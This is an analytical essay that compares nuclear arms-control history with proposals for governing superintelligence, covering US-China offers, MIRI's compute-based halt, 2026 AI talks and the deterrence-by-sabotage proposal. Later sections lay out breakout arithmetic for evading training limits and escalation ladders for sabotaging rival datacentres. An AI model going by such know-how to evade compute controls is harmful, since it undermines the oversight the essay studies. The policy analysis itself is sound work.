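
Article VI wasn't in the superpowers' joint draft. Mexico proposed a separate article on disarmament that September because countries without the bomb feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status", in the words of American documents described in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018). Timerbaev thinks these countries would have refused to renounce nuclear weapons without the promise of disarmament. But Article VI has no deadline, and the nuclear powers only promised to negotiate. The superpowers also softened the wording on technology.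 Mexico wanted advanced countries to accept a "duty" to help others, according to a State Department telegram, but the final text says they "shall also co-operate in contributing".

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA lists India, France, Brazil and Argentina among the abstainers. Italy voted in favour but disliked its "second-class status".

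Aschenbrenner's offer has no equivalent of Article VI, because he doesn't promise that the United States would ever give up its own superintelligence. Countries without the bomb accepted inequality partly because the treaty described it as temporary, but China would have to accept an inequality that Aschenbrenner expects to last.

### Why most countries held back

In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only five more countries have built them since: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later gave them up. That is far fewer than many people feared, but it doesn't mean that the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped ten countries. A government can have reasons to want a bomb and still decide not to build one, and the countries most willing to sign the treaty may have had little interest in a bomb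 to begin with.

Researchers disagree about why more countries don't have nuclear weapons. Maerli and Lodgaard, two Norwegian analysts quoted by the National Security Archive, credit the treaty, its inspectors and years of American effort, and think many more countries would otherwise have the bomb. Etel Solingen credits the non-proliferation regime with some successes, but thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival at home may have mattered more. Bell and colleagues (2023) emphasise American policy. They argue that the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their nuclear programmes, and that its sanctions deterred others from starting.

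Help with peaceful technology was therefore only one of several inducements, and probably not the strongest for the countries most able to build a bomb. West Germany, for example, also had American protection. Under a NATO arrangement, its forces were equipped and trained to deliver American nuclear weapons by aircraft and missile, while the United States kept custody of the weapons. German diplomats repeatedly asked for assurances that the treaty wouldn't affect this arrangement. Countries like Japan and West Germany could do without a bomb partly because a nuclear-armed United States was defending them, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei offers China such protection.

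In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman explain how the different causes could work together. The superpowers had to coerce a few countries, much as members of a cartel punish those who undercut them. Coercion took enough resources that it was practical only if most countries complied voluntarily, which the offer of peaceful technology encouraged. Coe and Vaynman think the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

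On this account, the regime depended on the two rivals working together. The Soviets helped tighten inspections by insisting that the IAEA's rules also apply in Western Europe, where countries wanted to keep using their own inspectors. The Soviets distrusted a system run entirely by NATO members. American and Soviet negotiators took another year to settle this with the Europeans.

In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman understate the Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany. He also attributes growing American interest in nonproliferation to the Soviet Union gradually reaching parity. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron similarly sees Cold War arms control as a way for the superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If Nuti is right, the United States worked harder on nonproliferation as its lead over the Soviet Union shrank, which is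 almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's plan.

### How India made a bomb from a research reactor

India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, shows what can go wrong when a country shares technology with both peaceful and military uses. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and in 1956 the United States agreed to provide the heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The reactor, called CIRUS (for Canadian-Indian-US), started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Mumbai.

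India also had a chemical plant at Trombay that could dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can go into new reactor fuel or a bomb.

The safeguards were weak because the IAEA's inspection system didn't exist when Canada sold the reactor, as Dawn notes. Instead, India promised to use the plutonium only for peaceful purposes. According to a declassified summary of the terms held by the National Security Archive, India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, audit the fuel once a year and carry out "self-inspection". Canada could ask for a joint audit.

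India also interpreted "peaceful" to include some nuclear explosions. Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to use them for mining and digging canals, and India insisted it was free to develop them. In 1970 the State Department warned India that the United States would consider using plutonium from CIRUS in any explosive, whatever its purpose, a breach of the terms of its heavy water sale. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. Neither warning had much effect. In January 1972 the American embassy in New Delhi reported that it saw nothing anyone could currently do to change Indian policy, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

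On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, most likely made with plutonium from CIRUS. Schneider wrote in a cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), that the Indians "do not agree with our interpretation of the agreement". He also found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' earlier public statements about nuclear explosives.

Canada cut off reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had tried to talk India out of testing, but it didn't criticise the test afterwards and took over as supplier. CIRUS kept running until 2010 and produced much of the plutonium for India's nuclear weapons.

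India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its test is better evidence against the loose sharing of the 1950s than against the treaty. The treaty bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons and requires outside inspection, which would have addressed both weaknesses India exploited. But India refused to sign because its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, wanted to keep the option of a bomb, with China and Pakistan on its borders. American and Soviet officials discussed offering India security guarantees in 1967. According to another National Security Archive page, they never reached an agreement, partly because India decided that such promises wouldn't protect it in a nuclear conflict.

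Weiss (2003), in *Atoms for Peace*, concluded that the programme had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons. Persuasion lists France, Russia, Britain and India as countries that used "peaceful" plants to make bombs, and eight others that tried. Britain and Russia had tested bombs before Eisenhower's speech, so their bombs aren't evidence against Atoms for Peace. India is better evidence, because it would have needed more time to build a reactor like CIRUS by itself.

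### The case for American strength

Aschenbrenner could reply that American power was still necessary even without a monopoly, and there is good evidence for this. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that a country could reach "nuclear pregnancy" while obeying the treaty, by building everything it needed to make bomb fuel, and then leave and produce weapons quickly. He wanted the United States to maintain its presence around the world so that vulnerable countries wouldn't feel they needed the bomb. Bell and colleagues' examples also depend on American power, since Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, which protected them.

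But the United States had this power over countries that relied on it. It had much less influence over India, which could turn to Moscow, and it didn't make the Soviet Union give up its bombs. The record therefore supports Amodei's hope of attracting friendly and neutral countries better than his hope that the coalition's adversaries will eventually accept the same bargain. It would also support an agreement in which the United States and China jointly kept the most dangerous AI away from everyone else, though even that would require them to cooperate. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomacy with rivals, argues that great-power competition is now eroding the nuclear regime.

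Aschenbrenner might also defend his proposal by comparing China to the countries without nuclear weapons in 1968 rather than to the Soviet Union, since he would make the offer only after winning. The closest match would then be India, a large country facing a stronger rival that already had the weapon, and India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

He also explains in a footnote why some arms control is stable. When the superpowers had thousands of warheads each, a rogue country could build a few bombs without fundamentally threatening either of them. This helps explain how the nuclear regime survived India, Pakistan and North Korea building bombs. He expects no such stability in an AI race, so he wants to win before making an agreement. But the nuclear precedent isn't evidence that this would work, because the United States never won the nuclear race in the sense he means.

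### Sharing the benefits of AI but not the capability

The safest benefits to share are those the recipient can't use to build its own AI project. The table compares four things the leader could offer.

| What the leader shares | Nearest nuclear equivalent | What the recipient could use it for | What the leader could withdraw later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products, such as medicines | Radioactive materials for hospitals | Very little beyond their purpose | Future products |
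| Use of a model on the leader's own computers | Peaceful explosions carried out by a nuclear power | Dangerous knowledge, or answers to train its own model on | All access, at any time |
| Chips and datacentres | A research reactor | Its own AI project | Spare parts and newer chips |
| Model weights | A bomb that the recipient could copy | Anything the model can do | Nothing |

Article V of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered other countries the use of nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, without giving them the technology. Because the same explosives could be used as bombs, the nuclear powers would carry out the explosions themselves, at a price that excluded research costs. Brazil still objected that it wanted to develop its own devices. The service was never used, because peaceful explosions turned out not to be worth the effort. Access to superintelligence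 would be far more valuable, but a government that wants to control the technology may not accept being only a customer.

A customer can also lose its access. If China gave up its own AI projects and relied on models in American datacentres, Washington could cut off its access in any later dispute. China would be safer with datacentres of its own, but the United States would then have the same problem as Canada had with CIRUS, which ran for another 36 years after Canada stopped sending fuel.

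Finished products avoid much of this problem. A country without advanced AI could still use a vaccine that a superintelligence designed, and once its manufacturers knew how to make the vaccine, nobody could take it back. But China would need such an offer less than most countries, because it could probably develop many of these products with its own AI, if somewhat later.

The leader would also have to avoid using the benefits for other purposes. Corr, who supports Amodei's strategy, wants to offer China AI-enhanced goods and services if it stops its aggression against Taiwan and other neighbours, and would then use AI to defeat its censorship. That plan would give Chinese leaders a reason to refuse the offer, and Amodei's hopes of spreading democracy would give them the same reason.

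## How China might read a Western AI offer

No Western government has yet made China an offer like Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's, so nobody knows how Beijing would answer one. The best evidence is what Chinese officials have proposed and their talks with the Trump administration in 2026. The Soviet refusal of 1946 is also useful for testing the terms of such an offer, as long as the comparison accounts for the differences between the Soviet Union and China.

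### What Chinese officials have proposed

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference a year later. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he promoted open-source AI, offered to help developing countries, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He also said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform.

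Xi mostly wants AI to spread, while Aschenbrenner wants a nonproliferation regime and Amodei wants to keep chips from adversaries. If the US offered China medicines and model access in return for giving up its own AI projects, the offer would look a lot like the unequal access Xi complains about. Xi's proposals would also be hard to combine with a halt to AI development, since nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

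Speeches like these are weak evidence of what agreements a government would sign. In 1946, Gromyko proposed a complete ban on atomic weapons while the Soviet Union was trying to build its own.

There is a little evidence about how Chinese analysts see American AI companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a 2025 study of Chinese military researchers' writing on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, they may believe Washington is already running the kind of project that Aschenbrenner wants it to start.

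### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

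*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in the strategists' sense.

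The incident channel could be useful even if the talks go no further. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one country might alert the other when an AI agent breaks into computer systems there. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

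On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement wasn't in any written statement from the summit. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

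The Chinese news agency Xinhua described the conversation more generally. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It isn't clear whether the dialogue took place in November, as the governments had planned. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

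None of this limits what either country can build. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

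The American case for the talks might also make Beijing wary. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials value them partly for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The Soviets worried in 1946 that foreign inspectors would learn such things about them. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports Bessent's view from June, from which Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that he wants to reduce accidents without giving up any of the American lead.

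### The suspicion that Beijing wants to cheat

Some American analysts think China wants AI arms control so that it can break the rules. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons for its interest. First, American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies didn't. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. Second, China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up.

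They also think Beijing proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization to set the rules itself. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they edited it.

Their first reason is worth taking seriously. An American company that secretly broke a treaty would have to worry about the courts and about employees talking to reporters, while a Chinese company that broke it with its government's help would have much less to fear. Inspectors would therefore need physical evidence, such as the location of chips, and couldn't rely on each country to police itself.

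The second reason doesn't show that China's interest in arms control is in bad faith. A country that is behind would usually prefer a freeze even if it intended to comply, because a freeze would stop the leader from pulling further away. Xi's recent proposals are also more about sharing AI than limiting it, which doesn't fit well with the claim that China strongly prefers arms control.

Dodge and Hochberg propose that the United States cut off China's access to chips and other technology and develop AI as quickly as possible. Their plan wouldn't require Chinese cooperation, but it would do nothing to reassure a nuclear-armed country that believed it was about to lose everything.

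### How China differs from the Soviet Union of 1946

When Baruch made his speech, the Soviet Union had no working reactor and was more than three years from testing a bomb. China already has advanced AI, and in April the American government's testers estimated that its best model was about eight months behind. China would therefore have more to give up than the Soviet Union did, and it has better reason to think it can catch up.

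China has nuclear weapons, which Stalin lacked during the American monopoly. They reduce its fear of attack, which makes it safer both to negotiate and to refuse an offer. A strategy meant to make those weapons useless would take away the protection that makes negotiation bearable for China.

Chinese leaders might find inspection easier to accept than Stalin did. Large datacentres are already visible in satellite images, so inspectors wouldn't have to search the whole country for them, as they would have had to search the Soviet Union for uranium. But they would still have to enter buildings full of commercial and perhaps military secrets.

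Trump and Xi also have warmer relations than Truman and Stalin did. They met three times between May and November 2026, while Truman and Stalin met only once, at Potsdam in 1945. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. That may not reassure Beijing much, since Trump's term ends in January 2029.

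The most hopeful difference from the nuclear case is that the United States and China both have reason to fear a superintelligence that nobody controls, whoever builds it. Both governments say they want humans to remain in control, but neither has said how much power it would give up to ensure that.

### Three offers compared with the Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan raised four questions that a Chinese negotiator could ask about any AI agreement: who stops first, who keeps the knowledge, who controls inspection and who can punish. The answers would be unfavorable to China under both Amodei's entente and the offer that Aschenbrenner proposes making after victory.

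Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a different deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). MIRI thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to superintelligence development before either had won the race.

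The table lists the terms as China might see them. Notes in brackets compare each term with the Baruch Plan from the rival's point of view.

| | Baruch Plan | Aschenbrenner's offer | Entente | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops first? | The Soviet Union | China, and the United States never has to (worse) | China, and the coalition never has to (worse) | Both stop together (better) |
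| Who keeps the knowledge? | The United States, until the last stage | The United States, indefinitely (worse) | The coalition, indefinitely (worse) | Each keeps what it has (somewhat better) |
| Who controls inspection? | A UN body, probably with a pro-American majority | Not specified, but probably the United States (worse) | Not specified, but probably the coalition (about the same) | A joint body, and each country also checks for itself (better) |
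| Who can punish? | A UN majority, with no veto | The United States (worse) | The coalition (about the same) | Either country (better) |

These are rough judgements, and the table leaves out some of each offer's terms. Aschenbrenner also promises noninterference and a share of the benefits of superintelligence, which could be worth far more than fuel for power stations. But Baruch promised that the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. Amodei's September proposal for a coordinated slowdown would do better on the first question than his original entente, although he still wants the democracies to stay ahead.

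MIRI's draft has drawbacks for China too. Each country would keep its existing models and skills, so if the agreement collapsed, the United States would resume development in the lead. A council, initially of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. If they had equal votes, neither could outvote the other, so each would have to rely on its own ability to retaliate. In 1946 Acheson and Lippmann said much the same about the Security Council veto.

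Inspection could even be mainly a burden on the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an imaginary crisis in which an American company has built AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows down. To avoid war, the United States slows down and lets China verify this, and China might also get access to an older American model. That would be almost the reverse of what Stalin feared. But China gets these terms by threatening war, so the scenario is a poor model for a friendly offer.

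### What the winner's promise is worth

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two states may be able to agree on terms today, but if one is about to become much stronger, it will be able to demand better terms later, and no court can hold it to the original agreement. The other state knows this and may decide to fight while it still has a chance. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war.

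The commitment problem would remain even if an American president sincerely promised not to interfere in China's affairs and Chinese leaders believed the president meant it. They would still have to ask what the United States would do once it had the power to ignore the promise. Aschenbrenner would have the United States make the offer just before it gained that power, so China would find the promise hardest to believe when his plan most depended on it.

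Patell and Guest divide the problem into two parts, one of which is that a more powerful United States would have different incentives. It might lose some reputation or money by breaking a promise, but those losses could look trivial beside the gains from permanent dominance. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

Governments also change. New leaders might not feel bound by the promise, and power might change the ones who made it. If each four-year presidential term had a 90% chance of passing without a breach, the chance of getting through ten terms would be about 35%. Aschenbrenner thinks the leading side's advantage could become permanent, so the promise would have to last indefinitely.

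Suppose China's leaders score having their own superintelligence and full independence at 100, and accepting the American offer at 70 if the United States keeps its promises. Being at America's mercy scores 0, whether they raced and lost or accepted the offer and the United States broke its word.

Racing is then worth 100 times China's chance of catching up, and accepting is worth 70 times the chance that the United States keeps its promises. China should accept only if accepting is worth more than racing.

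| China's chance of catching up | Value of racing | China accepts if the chance that the promise holds is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 71% |
| 20% | 20 | 29% |
| 5% | 5 | 7% |

The last row of the table illustrates Aschenbrenner's argument for waiting, because China needs very little trust to accept an offer once it has almost no chance of winning. If McGuire is right that China thinks it can catch up, China is now closer to the first row, where any president would find it hard to persuade.

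But the promise becomes less likely to hold as China falls behind, because China can do less to punish the United States for breaking it. If Chinese leaders thought a dominant America was only 5% likely to keep its promises, they would keep racing even in the last row, because 3.5 is less than 5. They might also consider sabotage, which the example leaves out.

The offer would be more attractive if China could restart its AI programme after the United States broke its promise. Suppose China kept enough chips and engineers to do this, so that accepting a promise that was later broken was worth 20 instead of 0. With a 50% chance of catching up, China would then accept if it thought the promise had more than a 60% chance of holding, down from 71%. With a 20% chance of catching up, it would need hardly any trust. But China could also use those chips and engineers to break the agreement itself.

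### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show what they call restraint by convincing rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. Public promises are the simplest way to do this, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

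They have more hope for what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to overpower its rivals later. Some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A more modest measure would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American AI models behave. This would reassure China only if it believed that the American military was using the same model with the same rules.

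Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic. They think no realistic commitment can change the calculation when a state's survival is at stake.

Patell and Guest reply that China may never face such a stark choice. It might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, they would put the chance of all three at 12.5%. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep them from starting a war.

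This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's timing, because once the United States is clearly going to win, China can no longer hope that the first two dangers are imaginary. Patell and Guest agree that reassurance is hardest then, and would expect it to do more good while the outcome is still uncertain.

### Whether to make the agreement before anyone wins

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that an early agreement wouldn't last because breaking out of it would be too easy. A country that secretly restarted its programme could gain a decisive advantage within months. He compares an AI halt to a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to cheat could threaten all the others. He also cites the failure of naval limits between the world wars, when technology was changing quickly.

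His strongest point is that the warnings that persuade governments to sign a halt could also tempt them to cheat. Governments will accept a halt only if they believe superintelligence is extremely powerful, but those that do will also see how much they could gain by getting it first. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill its makers can answer that there would be nothing to gain. That answer depends on leaders believing they couldn't control it, and a leader who was unsure might still take the risk.

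Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that advanced AI needs thousands of specialised and expensive chips. The halt would work roughly like this:

1. Governments find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections, and keep track of new ones.
2. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
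3. Developers need approval to train a model with more than 10²² calculations, and may not use more than 10²⁴.
4. Governments also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.
5. Countries that break the rules face sanctions at first, and other governments can ultimately disrupt their AI projects.

The training limit is strict, at about a quarter of the calculations DeepSeek used for R1. People could still use existing models, and Scher and colleagues would allow safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

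How well this prevents breakout depends on how many chips a violator can get. At half its top speed, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the low-precision arithmetic suited to AI training. Sixteen of them would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so a small hidden group of chips isn't much of a threat. But a government that expelled inspectors from a datacentre with 10,000 chips could pass the limit in 28 hours. With 100,000 chips, it could complete a training run a thousand times the limit in about four months.

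Nobody knows how much it would take to train superintelligence, so we can't work out from these figures how long a real breakout would last, but they show that Aschenbrenner's worry is reasonable as long as the large datacentres remain. Scher and colleagues admit this too. If countries shut down their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose instead to leave the chips running so that people could keep using existing AI, and they hope that inspection and the threat of punishment will be enough.

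The ban on research is meant to stop the limits from becoming useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The two limits differ by a factor of 100, so at that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one that the agreement would ban today. Controlling research is harder than counting chips, because a researcher can test ideas on paper or in private. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills, so governments could interview many of them, but this would be very intrusive.

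Their best argument against Aschenbrenner is that waiting makes an agreement harder. Chips will spread to more places, governments may build secret datacentres, and once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors will have to control its use as well as prevent new training. Nobody can predict when that will happen. Waiting until the United States has won also risks losing control of AI before then.

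An early halt would also ease the commitment problem, because neither country would have to trust a rival that was already dominant. But if the halt failed, whichever country was slower to restart would face the problem again.

The United States would give up much of its lead under this agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is that sort of step, but it does not cover chips or training. The United States could not get the same result by halting alone, which they estimate would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up.

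### The campaign for a "Baruch Plan for AI"

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist based in Italy, started the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. It has ten member organisations and more than 40 advisers, but has run on about $60,000 in funding and a lot of volunteer time. The coalition wants Trump and Xi to lead a global treaty that prevents superintelligence and keeps power from becoming too concentrated.

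MIRI concentrates on how to verify a halt, while Guerreschi is trying to get an American president to propose one. He has written long profiles of about a dozen people who might influence Trump, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon. He hopes to appeal to Trump's liking for big deals, and points out that Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who isn't a member of the coalition, has called the Baruch model "an important avenue to explore".

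Guerreschi's best point is that a treaty signed by a hundred other countries would achieve little without the United States and China. But he assumes that Xi is already largely willing, because Xi has often called for global AI governance. Xi's speeches are weak evidence of this, since in them he mostly asks for wider access to AI. They also don't show whether China would let foreign inspectors into its datacentres.

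The name could also cause problems. Campaigners use it for a bold attempt to control a dangerous technology, but the Soviet government saw the original as a way to stop its own programme while the American one continued. Chinese officials who know that history would probably look first at the order of the stages in a Western offer.

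## Deterrence by sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction

Superintelligence Strategy, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, starts from what rival countries can do to each other without an agreement. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's strategies, by contrast, depend on China accepting their terms, and MIRI's depends on governments signing a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

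### Why they expect sabotage

Suppose a government sees that a rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may soon dominate everyone else if it can control the system, and if it can't, the system endangers everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the government's survival is at risk either way, so it will disable the project before the rival can finish. The rival can foresee this and therefore has no reason to try. An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on whether Tegmark or Amodei is right about how hard superintelligence would be to control.

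The government could respond at several levels:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical strikes on datacentres

The steps above these are wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government that starts with the lower steps can show that it is serious while the rival still has time to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They don't want anyone to attack ordinary AI services. They propose that governments tell each other which projects they find threatening, and build datacentres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could come later. The rest of their strategy aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and keep the United States competitive.

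### The case against seeking a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues reject what they call the monopoly strategy, in which the United States would gather its best researchers and a huge number of chips at a remote site, reach superintelligence first and dictate terms. They have in mind the Manhattan Project-style programme that a congressional commission recommended in 2024. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect China to notice such a project and attack it. The site would be hard to defend, and if China did not act, it would risk American domination or an American accident.

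They also claim that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. It plausibly describes what the superpowers could do. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax.

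Mutual assured AI malfunction is less convincing as a description of how anyone behaves. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies are planning a recursion, which the threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage, apart from export controls. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote more cautiously that the world "may soon enter" this kind of deterrence.

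### When a state would attack

A state should sabotage a rival's AI project if it expects to lose more by letting the project finish than by attacking it. *L* is the loss from the rival's success, *p* is the chance that the project would cause that loss, *s* is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *C* is the expected loss from the attack itself, including retaliation.

Letting the project continue has an expected loss of *pL*. Sabotaging it has an expected loss of *C* + (1 − *s*)*pL*, where the second term accounts for the chance that the sabotage fails. The state should therefore sabotage the project if *spL* is greater than *C*.

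For example, using invented numbers, suppose China would lose 100 if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China resorted to sabotage, it would lose 5 and face a 20% chance of a war in which it would lose another 100, so *C* is 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25.

| What China faces | *p* | *s* | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from sabotage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear bid for dominance in a few datacentres | 60% | 80% | 60 | 37 | Attack |
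| The same datacentres, but ambiguous evidence | 20% | 80% | 20 | 29 | Wait |
| A clear bid, with computing spread over many sites | 60% | 30% | 60 | 67 | Wait |
| Ambiguous evidence and many sites | 20% | 30% | 20 | 39 | Wait |

In this example, China attacks only when *s* times *p* is above 25%. Either poor detection or distributed computing is enough to make it wait, even though its fear of American superintelligence is the same in every row. The American government could therefore reduce the danger of sabotage by hiding its project or distributing its computing.

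### Watching a rival's laboratories

Jason Ross Arnold thinks the most serious problem with the proposal is that AI progress is hard to observe. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies who count chips and datacentres could miss better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient ways of learning from data. He cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials. American intelligence agencies might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence.

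He adds that there are at least a dozen American laboratories to watch, many with several sites, and that Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. A government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower. A spy close enough to judge a rival's model may also be close enough to steal it, so the rival has good reason to keep even peaceful observers out.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a bid for dominance, and a spy agency raises the alarm over 90% of those bids and 30% of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so only a quarter of its alarms would be correct. With the costs in the table, China would ignore the alarms. But if covert sabotage had an expected cost of only 10, China would attack after every alarm, and three-quarters of its targets would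 be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They want inspections and other checks to reduce the danger. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need to threaten sabotage to get inspectors in, but would need inspectors to know when to threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with ordinary spying and add inspections as the threat of sabotage gave them a reason to cooperate. That could work, but only if it happened while datacentres were still easy to see and laboratories still easy to spy on.

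China also has to believe that American laboratories might build superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could have excellent spies in American laboratories and still not understand the significance of their reports. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the danger as American ones.

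### Where to draw the line

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to work, and three concern the line a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to carry out the dangerous activity without crossing the line, other countries must be able to see when it crosses, and everyone must know where the line is.

Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. Developers can also approach the line gradually, letting AI do a little more of the research each month, so no single step seems worth a war. Amodei's September essay suggests that this gradual shift has already begun.

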